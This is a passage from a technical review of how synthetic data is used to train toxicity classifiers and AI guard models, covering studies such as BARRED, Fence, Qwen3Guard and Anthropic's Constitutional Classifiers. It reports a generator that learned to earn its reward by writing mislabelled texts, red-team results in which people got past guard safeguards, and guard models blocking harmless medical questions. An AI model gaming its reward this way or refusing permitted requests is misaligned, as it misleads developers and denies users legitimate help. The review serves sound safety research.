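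The researchers then filtered the texts with a classifier trained on the original data, keeping only those to which it gave the intended label with a confidence of at least 0.7. This removed between 43% and 96% of the toxic texts, but no more than 14% of the harmless ones.

The table gives macro F1 in percent, first for classifiers trained on original texts and then for classifiers trained only on synthetic texts. The last column is for training sets with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant drop.

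| Dataset | Synthetic toxic texts kept | Original → synthetic, all texts | Original → synthetic, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate speech | 13% | 65.9 → 75.9 | 85.1 → 83.1 |
| HatEval, hate speech | 55% | 65.8 → 77.8 | 82.1 → 82.5 |
| Stormfront, hate speech | 57% | 70.5 → 50.7 | 84.4 → 40.3* |
| Davidson, hate speech | 4% | 92.4 → 45.7* | 92.6 → 75.7* |
| GermEval, German toxicity | 13% | 52.3 → 36.2 | 56.9 → 61.0 |
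| Patronising language | 23% | 64.2 → 62.7 | 81.5 → 73.4* |

Synthetic data came close to real data on Founta and HatEval when the labels were balanced, but fell far behind on Stormfront and Davidson. Four of the 12 differences were significant, and synthetic data did worse in all four. The other eight don't show that synthetic data matched real data, because each rests on only five test runs, and even the 20-point drop on Stormfront was not significant. The German result is especially hard to interpret because the classifier trained on real data did little better than guessing.

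The test also seems to have favoured synthetic data. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz tested the classifiers on parts of the original training data, which they had already used to fine-tune Curie and train the filter, so the synthetic texts could contain phrases from the test posts. All the tests were in-domain.

When the researchers added synthetic texts to the original data, results for patronising language improved by about two points, though the researchers did not test the gain for significance. Hate speech classifiers generally did not improve. The researchers suspect that Curie's safeguards limited the hateful text it could write. Their filtering figures do not fit this explanation well, because the filter rejected 77% of the patronising texts but only 45% of the hateful texts for HatEval and 43% for Stormfront. The safeguards may have made the hateful texts less varied without making the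 filter reject them, but the researchers did not measure that.

Curie is now a very old model. *ToxiLab* (2024) found that newer open models often wrote repetitive toxic text when prompted, but a fine-tuned Mistral model came close to GPT-4. Some developers now train guard models entirely on synthetic data.

### Plateaus, degradation and model collapse

Pecher and colleagues mostly found that accuracy plateaued as they added synthetic examples. It sometimes dropped when they went from 150 to 200 examples, but they link these drops to training settings, which they changed as the sets grew.

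*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical model that can account for both. In the model, texts are points in two clusters, one for each label. The generator estimates the centre and spread of the clusters from a limited number of real texts, then produces new points from its estimates. With more of these points, the classifier can learn the generator's estimates more exactly, but it also learns the errors in them. Its performance could therefore plateau even if every label is right.

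Wrong labels can make the classifier worse. Let ε be the share of synthetic examples with the wrong label. A checker keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ρ of the wrongly labelled ones. The accuracy of the classifier depends partly on

λ = φ(1 − ε) − ρε

λ is the number of right labels minus the number of wrong labels that remain after any checking, per example generated. For ChatGPT's hate speech edits, a checker that keeps 90% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones would raise λ from 0.16 to 0.44. If λ is negative, the synthetic examples push the classifier in the wrong direction, and adding more does more damage.

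Synthetic data can also make language models worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models on pairs of answers in which a person or another model had marked the better one. A budget of $1,000 bought about 98,000 synthetic pairs or 769 human ones. They measured how often a model judge preferred each trained model's answers to reference answers. On requests for help, two models' scores levelled off as the synthetic data grew, but Olmo 3 7B's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic results on requests for help, but none did on summaries.

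Model collapse is the decline of generative models when developers repeatedly train new ones on the output of earlier ones. Each model learns from an imperfect sample of the previous model's writing, so errors accumulate. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a certain kind of insult and each new model learns from 1,000 texts. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts contains the insult, which leaves the model no examples to learn it from. *Collapse or Thrive* found collapse in all its experiments where synthetic data replaced all the real data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it prevented collapse. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs theoretical cases where collapse happens even when data accumulate in this way.

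Nobody appears to have demonstrated model collapse in harm classifiers. Experiments with synthetic toxic text usually involve one round of generation and training, so a poor result is not model collapse. The nearest test is by Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023), in *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*. They trained a classifier on human-labelled texts, had it label a large collection of tweets, and kept the labels it was most confident about. They then trained a new classifier on both sets and repeated the process, training four classifiers in all.

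Macro F1 rose by up to 1.5 points on two datasets, one of offensive tweets and one of abuse aimed at chatbots. The gains were smaller when the researchers also added altered copies of the tweets, made with random word edits or back-translation. But people wrote the original tweets, and the human-labelled texts stayed in the training data throughout. A stricter test would have models write the texts too, and would use each new classifier to filter the training data for the next generator.

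## Guard models trained on data generated from a written policy

A company that writes a new rule for its chatbot has no labelled examples of the chatbot breaking it. Finding and labelling real violations is slow, so many developers have a language model generate training texts from the rule's wording. Small guard models trained on these texts can match or beat much larger models given the rule in a prompt, at least on narrow tasks. But language models often generate the test texts too, and guard models that do well on public benchmarks can do badly on newly written prompts.

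### Why a prompt is often not enough

A developer could skip the training and give a general model the policy along with each text. GPT-5.5 did this best in the *SafePyramid* (2026) tests, but it averaged only 54.2% on the benchmark's main measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an open model designed to apply custom policies, averaged 23.6% when it had to apply a whole policy and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. It evidently could apply many of the rules separately but had trouble applying them together.

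Some guard models' verdicts also depend little on the policy. *LPG* (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". This is like a counterfactual example, but with the policy edited instead of the text. Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% with step-by-step reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to follow custom policies, switched only 36% of the time. It may have learned what usually breaks a rule instead of how to apply the rules it is given.

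Speed and cost are also reasons to train a small model. A guard model has to read every message, and a large model that reasons about a long policy each time is slow and expensive.

### From a written rule to training texts

In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) built training sets from a written rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples of the kind of text the guard model would see. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote and checked all the training data. For example, a shop that wanted to stop its chatbot from giving tax advice would supply that rule and a few ordinary conversations with customers.

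GPT-5 mini first lists dimensions, which are differences between conversations that affect whether they break the rule. Here they might include whose taxes the customer asks about and how specific the chatbot's answer is. The model then lists cases within each dimension, such as "the chatbot states the sales tax included in a price", and estimates how likely each one is. Asking for a list with probabilities brings out rarer cases than asking for a single case, which tends to produce the most typical one.

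A program then picks a dimension, a case and a label at random, and GPT-5 mini writes a conversation that fits all three but is hard to classify. If the case is a question about business expenses and the label is "allowed", a customer might ask whether freelancers can deduct the cost of a laptop, and the chatbot might reply that many do, but that it can't comment on individual cases.

Three copies of GPT-5 mini now debate the label. One, the advocate, always defends the intended label. The other two are judges, one told to catch every possible violation and the other to count only clear ones. If either judge doesn't accept the label, both judges read all the arguments and answer again. The text passes only if both settle on the intended label within two rounds. Here, one judge might keep objecting that "many do" amounts to advice.

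GPT-5 mini then receives the objection and rewrites the conversation, keeping the same case and label. In the new version, the chatbot might decline to discuss deductions and offer an invoice showing the tax paid. The judges debate the rewrite, and the program discards any text that keeps failing. Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 texts for each rule this way and trained small models on them.

The rewritten conversation about the laptop is correctly labelled but much easier to classify. Some of the published examples have the same problem. In one, an answer about eye infections was supposed to list symptoms without giving health advice. One judge objected, and the rewrite dropped the symptoms. Requiring both judges to agree may therefore remove some of the hardest examples, much as classifier filtering did with paraphrases. Other rewrites corrected plain mistakes, such as a first draft that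 gave three named technicians' coordinates in a conversation that was supposed to keep employees' locations private.

### Results on four rules

Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks. The guard models had to check how a chatbot handles repeated messages, whether it reveals employees' locations, whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions, and whether a text gives health advice. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on tests that people compiled and labelled, then on tests that GPT-5 mini wrote and a person checked.

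| Classifier | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 94 / 90 | 87 / 98 | 92 / 93 | 73 / 94 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 90 / 90 | 82 / 97 | 80 / 58 | 85 / 97 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, prompted | 89 / 86 | 77 / 93 | 87 / 88 | 75 / 81 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, prompted | 52 / 60 | 70 / 85 | 52 / 53 | 80 / 91 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trained | 96 / 93 | 87 / 98 | 93 / 98 | 89 / 99 |
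| Qwen 2.5 14B, prompted | 48 / 54 | 53 / 59 | 50 / 40 | 60 / 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained | 93 / 91 | 85 / 97 | 92 / 98 | 85 / 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, trained | 92 / 88 | 80 / 95 | 87 / 91 | 79 / 95 |

Training raised GPT-4.1 nano's average on the human tests from 64% to 91%. It matched or beat GPT-5 mini, which had written its training data, on every test, but on three of the four human tests it led by at most about three texts. On the human tests, the trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen trailed GPT-5 mini on two tasks, tied with it on one and beat it only on health advice, where Qwen tied with GPT-4.1. Mazza and Levi nevertheless write that the trained Qwen surpasses frontier models.

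Health advice is the most informative task because its human test came from an existing collection. For the first two rules, the existing benchmark had only 34 and 22 cases, and the researchers added human-labelled cases to reach 158 and 112. For the plans, an annotator put a different fault into each of 82 correct plans. On the 200 health texts, GPT-4.1 nano led GPT-5 mini by 16 points, or about 32 texts. Part of that lead may come from the 20 unlabelled examples, which were from the same collection as the test and gave the generator a style to imitate.

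The health results also show why model-written tests can be misleading. Every model, including those not trained on synthetic texts, did better on GPT-5 mini's test than on the human one. GPT-5 mini scored 94% on its own test and 73% on the human one. A person had checked the labels, but GPT-5 mini still determined what a difficult case looked like. The trained model's 99% on GPT-5 mini's test is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with real users.

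### What the debate and the dimensions contribute

In one experiment, Mazza and Levi trained a model on unchecked texts. Its accuracy was 58% on human test data and 65% on model-written test data. With the debate, accuracy was 85% and 99%. They don't name the task, but 58% is about what an untrained Qwen 14B scored on health advice, so the model may have learned almost nothing from the unchecked texts.

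The fall is larger than expected from random label noise. For the plans, Mazza and Levi recorded 1,350 debates. If these produced the 1,000 training texts, about a quarter of the debates ended in rejection. Even if all the rejected texts had wrong labels, a classifier should still learn something from a training set with three right labels for every wrong one. The unnamed task may have had many more errors. The errors may also have followed a pattern. A model asked for an allowed text that looks like a violation can easily write a real violation, and the wrong labels would then cluster at the boundary the classifier has to learn.

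Having a single model criticise and revise its own texts worked no better than leaving them unchecked, with 53% accuracy on human test data and 65% on model-written data. Mazza and Levi think a model checking its own work tends to repeat its first judgement. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) uses a similar self-check, in which the generator reconsiders its own labels.

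These experiments show that checking matters, but they don't show that debate does, because Mazza and Levi didn't try having two judges simply vote, which would take less compute and might work as well. In more than 30% of the debates about plans, the judges did not immediately agree on the intended label. Sometimes one persuaded the other, but a judge that changes its verdict isn't necessarily right, especially when the advocate argues for only one side. All the participants were the same model, so they could all misread the rule in the same way.

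The same concern applies to *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), where Claude models wrote the attacks, acted as the agent and judged the results. Its developers acknowledge that the models may share biases and that they never measured the accuracy of the training labels. Checking labels doesn't have to take long. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people each checked 128 items from a guard model's dataset, and one of them disagreed with a single label. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate of about 4%, but it would easily reveal failure rates as high as those found in ChatGPT's hate speech edits.

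Accuracy rose quickly as Mazza and Levi used more of the listed cases, then levelled off, which suggests that the dimensions help. They repeated each measurement with five random selections of cases, so one lucky selection is unlikely to explain the trend. They didn't train a model on texts generated without any dimensions, so the full benefit of dimensions is unknown.

### Making synthetic queries resemble real ones

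Even with perfect labels, a guard model can learn to recognise model-written prose instead of violations. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tried to prevent this at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Like *ToxiGAN*, their method uses a generator and a discriminator, but both are prompted language models. The generator writes queries that break a rule, and the discriminator picks which of two queries is real and explains its choice. A third model uses those explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, keeping what made synthetic queries pass as real and removing what revealed them as synthetic. The cycle repeats until it brings little further improvement or reaches a set limit.

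Lakara and colleagues applied the method to two of the bank's services. The guard model had to catch prompt injections (attempts to override a model's instructions) in a search engine over financial reports, and off-topic questions in a customer service chatbot. They trained it on 500 real harmless queries and 500 synthetic violations for the search engine, and 250 of each for the chatbot. The tests contained only real, human-labelled queries.

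| Classifier | Prompt injection: macro F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.45 | 80% | 0.44 | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73 | 78% | 0.45 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on single-pass data | 0.86 | 92% | 0.45 | 73% |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on data from the full cycle | 0.92 | 95% | 0.66 | 76% |

The untrained Gemma scored the same as a classifier that never flags anything. GPT-5.2's scores on prompt injections imply that it caught about 100 of the 114 violations but also flagged about 115 of the 467 safe queries. The comparison favours the trained Gemma because it had learned from hundreds of the bank's own harmless queries, while GPT-5.2 had only a prompt that another model wrote.

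The comparison with single-pass data, which came from one run of the generator without feedback, is fairer. The published scores imply that the classifier trained on single-pass data caught only about two of the 46 off-topic questions. The classifier trained on data from the full cycle caught about 22, a large improvement, but it also wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 on-topic questions, so its overall accuracy was slightly below that of a classifier that never flags anything.

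The single-pass data may have failed because only the violations were synthetic, as in the steering experiments. A classifier that had learned to flag model-written prose would flag almost none of the test queries, which people wrote. Single-pass data may have worked much better for prompt injections because they contain more obvious clues.

This design also made the discriminator hard to improve. When Lakara and colleagues let the cycle rewrite its instructions too, the discriminator drifted into detecting harmful content, because the harmful query was always the synthetic one. They therefore kept its instructions fixed. Generating harmless queries as well as violations would address the cause, since being synthetic would no longer predict the label.

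The problem is less serious for guard models that check a chatbot's answers, because a language model writes those in real use too. *Backprompting* (2025) applies this to health advice. A model turns each existing text into a question and then answers it, producing a new text much like a chatbot's real output. To save labour, the method groups similar answers, and a person labels only the one at the centre of each group. The other answers in the group get the same label, which works only if the groups don't mix allowed and forbidden answers.

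### Treating generated labels as unreliable

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) assumed that many generated labels are wrong. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, they trained a guard model with only 300 million parameters to detect unsafe prompts. They had an open model without safeguards generate or paraphrase up to a million user queries, half of them safe. The table shows the guard model's F1 in percent with different amounts of this data.

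| Added synthetic queries | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 63.2 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| 100,000 | 58.9 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 85.9 |
| 500,000 | 56.0 | 66.1 | 79.6 | 86.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 55.4 | 64.7 | 85.5 | 88.1 |

On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts with human labels, scores peaked at the smallest amount of synthetic data. On the OpenAI set, which also draws on real use, scores improved by at most three points. The steady rise on HarmBench is weak evidence of a better classifier because the test contains only unsafe prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

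Ilin and colleagues tried three ways to clean the data. One removes texts that the classifier still gets badly wrong after several rounds of training. In ordinary training, such texts are hard to separate from the rest, so the researchers trained a model to minimise

J = L − H(L)

where L is the usual training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and H(L) is the entropy of the losses, a measure of how spread out they are. Subtracting the entropy makes the suspect texts form a separate group with high losses, which the researchers then delete. On existing training sets, this raised F1 on all four tests, including from 49.2% to 58.9% on ToxicChat. But a high loss can also mean that a text is hard and correctly labelled.

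Another method keeps a synthetic text only if it is similar enough to a real one:

max over real texts r of cos(f(s), f(r)) ≥ 0.60

Here s is the synthetic text and f turns a text into a vector. For queries based on ToxicChat, this filter raised F1 from 55% to 77%, a much larger gain than any amount of unfiltered data had produced. The real texts came from a small validation set. If that set overlapped with the test set, part of the gain would come from choosing training data that resembled the test set. The filter also needs some real examples before it can help with a new rule.

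In the last method, from Ilin and colleagues, several language models vote on each label. A text is dropped if the models confidently disagree with its label or don't detect the kind of harm it is supposed to contain. Mazza and Levi instead send rejected texts back for rewriting.

#### When the generator gets a reward for difficulty

Ilin and colleagues also trained a generator to write harder examples. They fine-tuned it on texts that were difficult for their guard model, leaving out the 20% with the highest losses because those were the most likely to be errors. They then trained the guard model on 10,000 new texts. Its F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points on three of the tests but fell from 68.6% to 57.2% on ToxicChat. The area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat, which covers all possible thresholds, rose from 73.7% to 78.3%. The guard model was therefore better at ranking unsafe prompts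 above safe ones, but its threshold no longer suited the test.

Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the generator whenever the guard model misclassified one of its texts. The generator soon learned to earn the reward by writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones and the reverse. After two rounds, the guard model's F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 47.0% and its area under the curve to 69.4%. Mislabelled texts and good counterfactuals can both make a classifier's prediction differ from the label, so a reward for difficulty needs a separate check that the label is correct.

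### How general guard models get their data

Some guard models cover dozens of kinds of harm and train on far more data. According to *TRACE* (2026), Meta's first Llama Guard, from 2023, used about 14,000 examples, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, used 1.19 million.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team combined human-labelled and synthetic data. Models wrote prompts for each category of the team's safety policy, starting from examples and lists of keywords. The team generated unsafe answers with base models, which refuse less because they have had no safety training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. The resulting labels had an F1 above 0.9 against a small human-labelled set, but the team acknowledges that errors remained.

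The Qwen team also generated pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. In its example, one prompt asks how to make a bomb and the other how to make a cake. The pair teaches the classifier that "make" is harmless, but "bomb" still appears only in the unsafe prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* handles this problem better because both prompts in its pairs contain the alarming words.

*HaloGuard 1.0*, from the start-up Astroware, generates its data from a written constitution with 2,940 subcategories. Of its 1.26 million training and test prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and the rest are everyday requests. An early version translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. Translating both the harmful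 and the harmless prompt in each pair removed that clue. The developers also keep each pair, with all its variants and translations, entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier isn't trained on a harmful prompt and then tested on its harmless counterpart.

On seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The benchmarks are independent of its generator but not entirely of its training data, because the developers used the published training sets of four of them as style references.

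Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also generates most of its training data from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Contractors supplied additional harmless queries to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 synthetic attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public demonstration, a more independent test because the attackers were human, four people got past the safeguards on all eight questions, one of them with a single method that worked on every question.

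### Unfamiliar prompts and harmless traffic

Public benchmarks can make guard models look better than they are. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports an average F1 of 90.0% on English prompts for its largest guard model, higher than any competitor tested. But the model has a strict and a loose setting, and this average uses whichever scored better on each benchmark. With either setting alone, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an older guard model. A developer who doesn't know which benchmark their users' prompts resemble would have to choose one setting.

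*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones, with labels from experts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while one of IBM's Granite Guardian models lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts in training. But nearly half of the public prompts were harmless, while 135 of the new ones were harmful and many disguised their purpose. This made the new test harder for any guard model that tends to let prompts through, so the fall can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

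Guard models also block some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), three small guard models caught at least 97.5% of high-risk medical queries but also blocked 3.8% to 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. If one question in 100 were high-risk, even the model with the fewest false alarms would block about four harmless questions for each high-risk one.

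False alarms on ordinary traffic can be just as common. Versions of *PGuard* (2026) stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries, fewer than Qwen3Guard did. When Anthropic tested its classifiers on 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could have been due to chance. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the successor to that system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. The prototype of Anthropic's system targeted a narrow set of dangerous scientific topics, which are easier to separate from everyday requests than the dozens of kinds of harm a general guard model has to recognise.
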